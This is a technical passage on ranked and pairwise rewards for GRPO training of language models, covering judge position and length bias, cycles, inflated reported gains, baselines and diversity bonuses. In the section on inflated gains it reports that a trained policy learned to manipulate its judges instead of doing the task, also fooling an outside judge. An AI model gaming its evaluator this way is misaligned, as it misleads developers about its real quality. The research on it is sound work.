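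*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) is a counterexample. Comparisons initially matched human scores better only because of where the scores fell on the scale, and recalibration removed the difference. GRPO would gain little from this kind of improvement because it subtracts the group's mean.

Comparing answers with each other helps when scoring them separately produces ties, but it does harm when the answers differ mainly in something the judge overvalues. Group-based training tends to produce both conditions at once, because rollouts from one policy are often close in quality. Neither method makes a general judge reliable on creative work. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet agreed with experts' preferences between stories only 60% and 62% of the time, and a judge trained for the task reached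 68.3%.

### Position bias

A judge has position bias if it favours an answer because of where the answer appears in the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judges compare the summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times, and therefore different summaries, on 24% to 53% of pairs.

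These rates mix bias with indecision, since a judge that guessed would also contradict itself on half the pairs. Its contradictions would split evenly, with 25% of pairs favouring the first position and 25% the second, whereas position bias would make the split uneven. With the article placed before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first position both times on 52% of pairs and the second both times on 1%. With the article after the summaries, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge leaned towards the summary next to the article.

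Rates are comparable or higher on other tasks. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges had an average error rate of 31% after a swap. On long-form writing, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory verdicts on 79% of the pairs in one dataset.

Newer judges may have less position bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found none in any of the 2026 language-model judges it tested. In *BayesJudge* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed very little position bias, but Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose the second position twice on 794 pairs and the first position twice on one. Developers often train with small or older judges to save compute, so they need to measure the bias of the judge they use.

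In group-based training, position bias mostly acts as noise. Suppose eight rollouts are equally good, and a judge compares every pair but always picks the rollout shown first. If the program always shows the lower-numbered rollout first, rollout 1 wins all seven of its comparisons and rollout 8 wins none, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1.53 and −1.53. These updates are worthless, but they don't teach the policy a consistent flaw, because the policy has no influence over the numbering.

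If every rollout is compared with the same reference answer and the reference always comes first, position bias lowers each rollout's chance of winning by a similar amount. This does little harm unless all eight rollouts lose, which leaves the group tied.

### Length bias

Length is different because the policy controls it. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were only 13 to 14 words longer than losers on average. The team then had the summarising models revise their drafts until their word counts were close to 10% of the article's length. After this change, the longer summary won 57% of the time, and the average difference was about one word.

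Not all of the 74% is bias, since a longer summary can contain more of the important facts, and the study has no human ratings to separate this effect from bias. But *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that verbosity bias remains in 2026 judges, including those without position bias.

To see what such a preference does to a reward, suppose eight rollouts are equally good and the longer one wins each comparison with probability 0.74. A rollout that is longer than k of the others has an expected win rate of

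$$\frac{0.74k + 0.26(7-k)}{7}$$

This rises from 0.26 for the shortest rollout to 0.74 for the longest. On every prompt, the four longest rollouts have above-average expected rewards, so the errors add up over training and the policy learns to write longer answers.

### Cycles

Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In a public collection of chatbot answers, Tripathi and colleagues found that A beat B and B beat C but A did not beat C in 7.6% of samples with a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge and 10.8% with an eight-billion-parameter one. A judge that guessed on all three pairs would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that such inconsistencies are more common when the compared models are closer in quality and when the judge is weaker.

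Suppose A, B and C are translations worth 95, 90 and 85, and the judge wrongly prefers C to A but gets the other two comparisons right. Each translation has one win and one loss, so all three have a win rate of 0.5. The standard deviation is zero, and so are the advantages, despite the two correct verdicts.

If a fourth translation worth 40 loses to all three, the win rates are 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 0. The advantages are then 0.58 for each of the top three and −1.73 for the last, the same as under a pass/fail check that only the last one fails.

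A knockout hides the cycle by comparing only two of the three pairs. The winner then depends on which answer sits out the first match:

| First match | Second match | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | C, A, B |
| B beats C | A beats B | A, B, C |
| C beats A | B beats C | B, C, A |

Evenly spaced rewards turn any of these orders into advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The knockout produces a full-sized update whose direction depends on the draw, whereas comparing every pair would have produced no update. If the judge gives scores during its comparisons, the program can average them instead of counting wins. *AuthorityBench* (2026) found that this gave better rankings than sorting by individual verdicts.

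Joint ranking cannot produce a cycle, because the judge writes a single order, but the relative order of two answers can change with the other answers in the prompt. Tripathi and colleagues had judges rank answers A and B alongside a third answer, then replaced the third answer. The order of A and B reversed in 7% to 11% of cases when the third answer came last in the prompt and in 14% to 17% when it came first. In a GRPO group, whether one rollout ranks above another can therefore depend on what else the policy wrote.

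### What swapping, ties and repetition can repair

Judging each pair in both orders cancels position bias. Shuffling the order needs no extra calls, but it only turns the bias into random error, which averages out over many calls.

Order swapping also exposes unstable verdicts that might otherwise form cycles. Zarei and colleagues took 800 sets of three summaries and kept those in which the judge chose the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of the remaining sets contained a cycle, but only 117 to 365 sets remained, depending on the judge and layout. The filter therefore removed most of the inconsistency by leaving pairs without a verdict.

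Allowing ties does not reliably make judges more consistent by itself. When the judges could answer "equal", their verdicts were inconsistent more often in six of eight settings, frequently because they declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. When the judges assessed four criteria separately, adding both a written analysis before the verdict and the option of a tie cut inconsistency by 44% to 65%.

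That improvement has a drawback for reward developers, because ties contribute no training signal even when they are correct. The judges now declared a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of the judgements and named a consistent winner on only 9% to 29%. Many of these ties may be right, since the summaries were nearly paraphrases.

Repeated judging reduces random variation. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. It took 11 votes for the majority to match the 50-vote result 95% of the time. Collecting 11 votes on every pair in a group of eight answers would take 308 calls.

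Taking more votes also amplifies a judge's bias. If a judge prefers a padded answer to a better short one in 60% of single verdicts, a majority of 11 independent votes prefers the padded answer 75% of the time. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't help, because the padded answer is longer in both orders. None of these repairs can remove an error that affects every comparison. Removing such an error requires a different source of evidence, such as a length limit, a program that checks facts or format, or a person.

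### How the same errors inflate a reported gain

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an answer's true quality Q, a bias B towards features such as length, and random error. Training against the judge raises both Q and B. If the same judge then tests the policy, the expected gain is

$$\Delta_{\text{reported}} = \Delta Q + \Delta B$$

Averaging over thousands of test prompts removes the random error but leaves ΔB. Switching to another judge removes ΔB only if the new judge's biases are unrelated to the first's, and a model from the same family may share many of those biases.

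Reported gains also depend on the test format. *Peering Through Preferences* found that models aligned with ranking data beat models aligned with ratings when the test compared answers, but not when it scored them. Human annotators also gave denser answers higher ratings but favoured accuracy when comparing answers. Testing a ranked reward only by win rate may therefore overstate its benefit.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, measured the inflation directly. They trained small Qwen3 judges to imitate the marks of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then used the small judges as rewards in GRPO and tested the resulting policies with the larger model. When the small judges scored without reasoning, most policies eventually reached the top mark of 9 from their training judge, while their marks from gpt-oss-120b rose and then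 fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

With judges that reasoned before scoring, gpt-oss-120b's marks now kept rising, but the researchers read one policy's answers and found that it had learned to manipulate judges instead of doing the task. That policy won about 90% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where the judge was GPT-4.1, a model from outside the experiment. Training on win rates within each group led to the same kind of false success and took about six times as long. An unrelated judge is a useful check, but the same manipulation can mislead it too.

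### Gains under human raters

Some gains also appear in human evaluations. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of answers, one from a trained four-billion-parameter model and one from the original model, in random order. They preferred the trained model's writing 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that training with a rubric reward improved the writing, but it doesn't show whether another reward would have done better.

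In the PrefBERT experiment, Li and colleagues report that GPT-4's average mark out of 5 rose from 3.59 to about 4, whether the reward came from PrefBERT or the preference-trained reward model. The average human mark rose only from 3.21 to 3.36 with PrefBERT, and fell to 2.55 with the reward model.

For a reward based on comparisons, the human test by Jia and colleagues was too small to show whether the gain was real.

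### A fair test

A fair test of ranked rewards would train the same policy on the same prompts and change only the method of obtaining judgements and converting them into rewards. Weng and colleagues did this for several graded rewards. Their full combination of rubric, overall mark and programmed checks beat an off-the-shelf reward model by 13 points on instruction following but by only 0.6 on WritingBench. The same approach could use one judge to compare independent scores, the ranks of those scores, pairwise win rates and joint rankings.

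The design would need several other controls:

- **Judging budget.** Comparing all 28 pairs in a group of eight means reading 56 answers. For about the same number of tokens, the judge could score each rollout seven times, and averaging seven marks would break many ties. Most of the training comparisons described earlier gave independent scoring only one call per rollout.
- **Seeds.** Each method needs several training runs, not just repeated evaluations of one. Averaging five runs per method cuts the noise in the difference between methods by more than half.
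- **Drift.** The test should compare checkpoints with the same measured KL divergence as well as the same number of steps.
- **Length.** Both policies could answer under the same word limit, or the evaluators could compare only answers of similar length. It is worth reporting the uncontrolled result too, since some tasks do need longer answers.
- **Held-out judge.** This should come from another developer, with no part in labelling the training data, and should both score and compare the answers. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study, puts the reason for a second judge in its title.
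- **Human ratings.** Raters from outside the team should see the answers in random order, without knowing which policy wrote them, and should be free to call a tie. If people truly prefer one policy 60% of the time, a study needs about 200 decided pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. At 55%, it needs nearly 800. Jia and colleagues had 46.

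## What a ranked reward optimises and what it gives up

Even with an accurate judge, a ranked reward has a slightly different objective from a graded score, because it rewards an answer for beating the policy's other answers to the same prompt rather than for its quality. The two objectives usually agree, but a ranked reward can favour risky answers, and it doesn't show whether a whole group is good or bad.

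### The chance of beating another draw

When a judge compares every pair, a rollout's reward is the share of its G − 1 comparisons that it wins. Its opponents are independent samples from the same policy, so its expected reward is its chance of beating one more sample. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) defines this chance as

$$P(y \succ \pi \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

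where x is the prompt, y the answer and π the policy. Evenly spaced ranks from a consistent scorer have the same target, even if the scorer never compares two answers.

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proposed rewarding each attempt with its win rate against other attempts by the same policy. They tested the idea on simulated control tasks, not on language.

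Each comparison counts as one win for the preferred answer, or half a win for each answer in a tie. The win rates in a group of G answers therefore add up to G/2, and the average reward is 0.5 at every step of training, whether the policy is improving or getting worse. To see progress, a developer needs a separate measure, such as the win rate against answers saved before training.

A ranked reward compares each response with others from the current policy, so a response's opponents change as the policy does. Suppose the policy's translations of a sentence have normally distributed quality, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. A translation worth 80 beats 84% of them. If training raises the mean to 85 and the spread stays the same, that translation beats only 31% and its advantage turns negative. Its advantage would also change sign under graded scores, but the objective would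 still be to maximise the average score, whereas with win rates the objective at each step is to beat the current policy.

Wang and colleagues prefer reference answers from an unchanging policy because these keep the objective fixed. They argue that using answers from the current policy as opponents makes the gradient noisier and training less stable.

However, changing the opponent during training does not necessarily change the final policy. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves that if the Bradley-Terry model describes the judge's preferences, the policy with the highest win rate against one opponent also has the highest win rate against any other.

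The opponent matters more when preferences form a cycle, because every answer then loses to some other. Swamy and colleagues aim for the minimax winner, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. In a cycle of three answers, the minimax winner gives each answer a third of the time. They prove that when a policy is trained against itself, the average of all the policies produced during training approaches this mixture. But developers usually keep only the last policy, which could favour any answer in the cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports experiments in which training against a mixture of the initial and current policies improved a model more than training against either alone.

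### Winning often and scoring high

Under a ranked reward, a narrow win counts as much as a wide one, so the answers that win most often may not have the highest average quality. Suppose a policy can translate an idiom in a cautious or a bold way. The cautious translation always has a quality of 80. The bold one has a quality of 85 in 70% of attempts and 20 in the rest, and the policy cannot predict which it will get.

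The bold approach averages 65.5, but it beats the cautious one 70% of the time. A ranked reward therefore favours it however often the policy currently uses each approach, and training leads to a policy that gets the idiom badly wrong 30% of the time. Accurate scores that are not divided by the standard deviation favour the cautious approach by 14.5 points.

Standard GRPO with graded scores would also wrongly favour the bold translation in groups of two. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that GRPO's target then reduces to pairwise comparisons of the scores. As the groups get larger, the target approaches the expected reward divided by the standard deviation, which favours the cautious translation.

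### What the group's mean does to a win rate

When each rollout is scored independently, subtracting the group's mean reward makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proves that this no longer holds when a rollout's reward depends on the other rollouts in its group.

Such a rollout has two effects: it earns a reward, and it changes the rewards of the others. An update that aimed to raise the group's total reward would count both in full. But GRPO compares each rollout with its groupmates, so a rollout that raises their rewards also raises the standard it has to meet. Apart from a constant factor, GRPO reinforces an answer y according to

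$$\mathrm{own}(y) - \frac{1}{G-1}\,\mathrm{ext}(y)$$

Here own(y) is the expected reward of y, and ext(y) is the expected total reward of the other rollouts in the group when y is included. Because ext(y) has a negative weight, lowering the others' rewards counts in a rollout's favour.

Win rates add up to G/2, so ext(y) is G/2 − own(y). Substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{own}(y) - \frac{G/2 - \mathrm{own}(y)}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,\mathrm{own}(y) - \text{constant}$$

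GRPO therefore multiplies a win-rate reward by G/(G − 1), which is 2 in groups of two and 1.14 in groups of eight. If the reward is only a win rate, this changes the size of the updates but not their direction. If a developer adds a win rate to a rubric score with equal weights, the win rate counts twice as much as intended in groups of two and 14% more in groups of eight.

A ranked reward depends on the competition that the paper criticises. An update designed to raise the group's total reward would get no signal from win rates, because their total never changes. However, the negative weight is a problem when a developer wants the rollouts to complement one another, as with a reward for variety.

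### Level, gaps and ties

The table shows the advantages for four groups of translations, with quality scored out of 100.

| Scores | Scores minus the mean | Standard GRPO | Standardised ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96, 94, 92, 90 | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 36, 34, 32, 30 | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 50, 20, 18, 16 | 24, −6, −8, −10 | 1.72, −0.43, −0.57, −0.72 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
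| 90, 90, 90, 90 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 (if the judge must pick an order) |

The excellent group and the poor group in the top two rows get identical advantages under all three methods. The policy moves towards a translation scoring 36 as strongly as towards one scoring 96, and away from one scoring 90 as strongly as from one scoring 30. Subtracting the mean causes this by removing the overall level of the group's scores, so it happens even without ranking.

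The other two rows show that ranking itself discards the size of quality differences. The translation worth 20 gets a positive advantage although it is far worse than the best one, and four equally good translations produce a full-sized update if the judge must pick an order. Average ranks, which *MatrixReward* applies to equal win rates, prevent such updates only when the judge's verdicts produce ties.

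Losing the absolute level of the scores isn't always harmful. Making a translation that scores 36 more likely than one that scores 30 improves the policy, and subtracting a baseline from an ordinary score introduces no bias over many groups. The risk comes from the small number of samples in each group. When the policy moves towards the 36, the added probability has to come from other answers, which may include a translation scoring 90 that the policy rarely writes and didn't sample in that group.

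### Putting correctness back

If a checker exists, a developer can combine its verdict with a ranking. For mathematics, Niu and colleagues add a small bonus to the checker's 1 or 0:

$$s_i = s_i^{\mathrm{rule}} + 0.1\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{r_{\max}}{r_i} - 1\right)$$

Here r_i is the rollout's rank and r_max is the last rank. The bonus never exceeds 0.1, so a wrong answer cannot score higher than a correct one. The program ranks the rollouts by correctness, then by length in steps of 2,048 tokens, and then by the Ranking Reward Model's order.

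If all eight rollouts are correct, however, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that difference up to full-sized advantages. Niu and colleagues therefore clip the advantages, so that a correct answer's is at least −0.001 and a wrong answer's is at most +0.001. The table shows the result when the program divides by the standard deviation.

| Rank | Bonus | Advantage before clipping | After clipping, all correct | After clipping, all wrong |
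|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0995 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0931 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.0762 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.0537 | −0.13 | −0.001 | −0.13 |
| 6 | 0.0322 | −0.71 | −0.001 | −0.71 |
| 7 | 0.0142 | −1.20 | −0.001 | −1.20 |
| 8 | 0.0000 | −1.58 | −0.001 | −1.58 |

Clipping restores the information about a group's overall reward level that subtracting the mean removed. If all the solutions in a group are correct, the update moves the policy towards the better half of them, and if all are wrong, it moves the policy away from the worse half.

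In a group of eight, the bonuses for first and second place differ by only 0.0005, while those for fifth and sixth differ by 0.02. The formula therefore mostly separates the better half of the group from the worse half, although Niu and colleagues say it strongly favours the top ranks.

Two policies were trained on mathematics and logic problems. The figures are average accuracies in per cent. The ranks-only version uses evenly spaced ranks instead of the checker's verdict plus a bonus.

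| Policy | Method | Mathematics | Logic puzzles | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 53.4 | 12.5 | 6,943 |
| 1.5 billion | DAPO | 54.0 | 17.6 | 9,536 |
| 1.5 billion | Hybrid reward | 55.4 | 24.8 | 6,484 |
| 1.5 billion | Ranks only | 55.5 | 18.8 | 6,727 |
| 8 billion | GRPO | 62.9 | 54.3 | 6,567 |
| 8 billion | DAPO | 64.2 | 63.3 | 5,871 |
| 8 billion | Hybrid reward | 65.9 | 64.8 | 5,025 |
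| 8 billion | Ranks only | 64.1 | 61.9 | 5,287 |

The hybrid reward beats GRPO and DAPO in all four comparisons, and its answers are shorter. The ranks-only version is about as good for the smaller policy in mathematics but worse elsewhere. It still depends on the checker because the ranks put correct solutions first.

In the group-size test described earlier, the lead over GRPO on mathematics was 1.0 point with groups of eight and disappeared with groups of 16, which leave fewer ties for the ranking to break. The experiment with shuffled ranks also showed that much of the gain doesn't depend on judging which correct solution is better.

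*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) uses another combination, in which a judge ranks only the answers that pass a checker. To test the judge's consistency, it repeated the judging four times for eight rollouts on each of 500 prompts. The average variance of a rollout's reward was 0.026 with independent scoring and 0.016 with joint ranking. This suggests that the judge is more consistent when ranking, but a reward with a narrower range would also vary less, and consistent judgements can still be wrong.

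### A floor under the baseline

A developer could also preserve the absolute level of reward by comparing each reward with a fixed baseline instead of the group's mean. Niu and colleagues tried this with a baseline of 0.5 for GRPO and 1 for their own method, but accuracy dropped significantly and training became unstable. With their hybrid reward and a baseline of 1, a correct answer gets an advantage between 0 and 0.1 and a wrong one gets between −1 and −0.9, so nearly all of the training signal discourages answers.

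Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, use a fixed standard only when the group falls below it. Their baseline is

$$b = \max(R_{\mathrm{min}},\; \bar r)$$

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and R_min is the lowest reward that counts as acceptable. If R_min is 60, the group with scores of 36, 34, 32 and 30 gets advantages of −24, −26, −28 and −30. The group with scores of 96, 94, 92 and 90 keeps its 3, 1, −1 and −3, because its mean is already above the floor.

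The method addresses a problem that Garg and colleagues observed with partial credit. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to rate two solutions to a problem, one correct and one incorrect. The reward was positive when the correct solution got the higher rating and negative otherwise, with larger values for more confident ratings. In one example, the policy rated the wrong solution higher and received −1. The group's mean reward was −1.125, so GRPO gave this failure an advantage of +0.125. With a floor of 0 on the baseline, the advantage is −1. In a typical batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of all rollouts were failures with a positive advantage.

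The floor made little difference to the final accuracy. These are average percentages over 16 attempts per problem.

| Training data | Test data | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Code | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Code | 47.0 | 47.2 |

Garg and colleagues conclude that the floor makes reasoning skills transfer better to new domains. The evidence for this is weak, since the two gains are 1.5 and 0.2 points, and CoRPO was 1.5 to 1.6 points worse in the domain it was trained on. CoRPO also learned more slowly at first. Halfway through training on code, it solved 75.6% of the hard coding problems in at least one of 16 attempts, against 87.0% for GRPO, though the two were nearly equal by the end. The slow start may have happened because the floor, as in the example with scores in the 30s, pushes all four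 translations down by similar amounts and gives little guidance on which are better.

In open-ended tasks, the floor is only as reliable as the judge's absolute scores. If the judge gives most answers a 9 or a 10, the group's mean is nearly always above the floor, and the method reduces to GRPO. A floor cannot work on ranks alone, because the mean rank is the same in every group.

*NGRPO* (2025) raises the baseline differently, by adding to the group an imaginary rollout with the highest possible reward. If four real rollouts all score 0 and the imaginary one scores 1, the mean is 0.2, and all four real rollouts get negative advantages instead of zero.

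Comparing answers with fixed references restores some of the information a ranked reward loses. The average number of wins over the references can rise during training, which shows progress, and a developer could set a floor, such as beating half of them. But without a floor, subtracting the group's mean still removes the group's overall level from the updates.

### Pressure towards one kind of answer

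Training on any reward for individual quality tends to reduce variety, because the policy gets the most reward by always giving its best answer. A ranked reward can strengthen this tendency when several kinds of answer are almost equally good.

Suppose a story can open in two styles, and a judge always gives one of them 91 and the other 90. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores differ by 0.01. The win rates differ by 0.5, because the preferred style wins every time the two meet. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* mentions 0.04 as the default weight of the KL penalty in a widely used training library. Under the standard KL-penalised objective with that weight, a policy that starts with an even split ends up using the preferred style 56% of the time with raw scores and more than 99.9% of the time with win rates. (Standard GRPO would also enlarge the one-point gap, by dividing by the standard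 deviation.)

Disagreement between raters reduces the pressure on the policy to give only one option. Swamy and colleagues describe a population in which half prefer one option and half prefer the other. A reward model trained on these preferences may score one option slightly higher by accident, and the policy then learns to give only that one. If the reward is the win rate taken directly from the raters, both options win half the time and neither is reinforced over the other. But a single judge with fixed preferences doesn't reproduce this balance.

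### Rewarding variety

Developers can add a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group, but GRPO weakens it. When two answers differ, each raises the other's bonus as much as its own, and GRPO gives the effect on other answers a negative weight. The bonus therefore keeps none of its intended weight in groups of two, a third in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proposes Team-GRPO, which credits each rollout with its contribution to the whole group:

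$$A_i = G\,\big[\bar r(\text{group}) - \bar r(\text{group without } i)\big]$$

The program calculates the group's mean reward, removes one rollout, recalculates the others' rewards and takes the difference. For bonuses based on pairwise distances, this needs no extra judge calls. (The formula needs at least three rollouts, because one answer left alone has nothing to differ from. For groups of two, the method estimates the missing part from other prompts.)

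The paper tested both methods on NoveltyBench, where a model gives ten answers to each open-ended prompt. The reward was a quality score multiplied by a term that grew with the answer's distance from the others in its group, so the experiment does not test ranked rewards. The policy was Qwen3.5-9B, and the results are averages over three training runs. Utility is the sum of the quality of the answers that are new among the ten, with later ones counting less.

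| Training | Utility | Distinct answers out of 10 | Quality of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

GRPO made answers less varied even though the reward explicitly favoured variety. When the prompt asked for a random prime number below 50, the GRPO policy trained with groups of two answered 23 in seven of ten attempts, while the Team-GRPO policy named six different primes. In groups of two, increasing the diversity weight from 1 to 2 made GRPO's answers less varied. The theory predicts this, because in a group of two the distance between the answers only enlarges the update towards the better one.

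Team-GRPO's lead in utility and variety is convincing. It held between checkpoints with equal KL divergence, and also when a language model from another developer judged the answers to 100 prompts. But GRPO's first answer was better at both group sizes, so Team-GRPO is the better choice for a user who wants ten ideas but not for one who reads only one answer.

Team-GRPO cannot replace GRPO for a pure win-rate reward. The mean win rate is 0.5 with or without any given rollout, so every advantage would be zero. To encourage both competition and variety, a developer could add GRPO advantages for the win rate to Team-GRPO advantages for the diversity bonus, but the paper did not test this.

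*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with a diversity bonus to train small models to play characters. The method splits each group into random pairs and has a judge compare each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts disagree, the method drops both answers from the update, so a group in which this happens to every pair leaves the policy unchanged. Otherwise, the winner gets a positive reward and the loser gets a negative one. The winner's reward is reduced if its answer is longer than the shortest winning answer.

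The diversity bonus measures how far an answer's meaning lies from the centre of a small subgroup. If the answers are too similar, they all get 0. Otherwise, the program rescales the distances so that the most unusual answer gets 1 and the most typical gets 0. The bonus then rewards an answer for being more unusual than its groupmates, not for making the whole subgroup more varied.

Cao and colleagues grouped each model's answers into clusters with similar meanings. The three-billion-parameter model averaged 3.28 clusters before training, 1.98 after GRPO and 2.27 after their method. Their method gave two smaller models 26% and 47% more clusters than GRPO, but still fewer than before training. The bonus in their method also lowered general response quality somewhat. The three-billion-parameter model scored 3.11 before training, 2.81 after training without the bonus and 2.60 with it.

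The version without the diversity bonus is the closest test here of whether comparisons themselves reduce variety. It produced 1.84 clusters, slightly fewer than the 1.98 from GRPO with scalar rewards. So for this model, comparisons reduced variety about as much as scores did, and the gain over GRPO came from the bonus.
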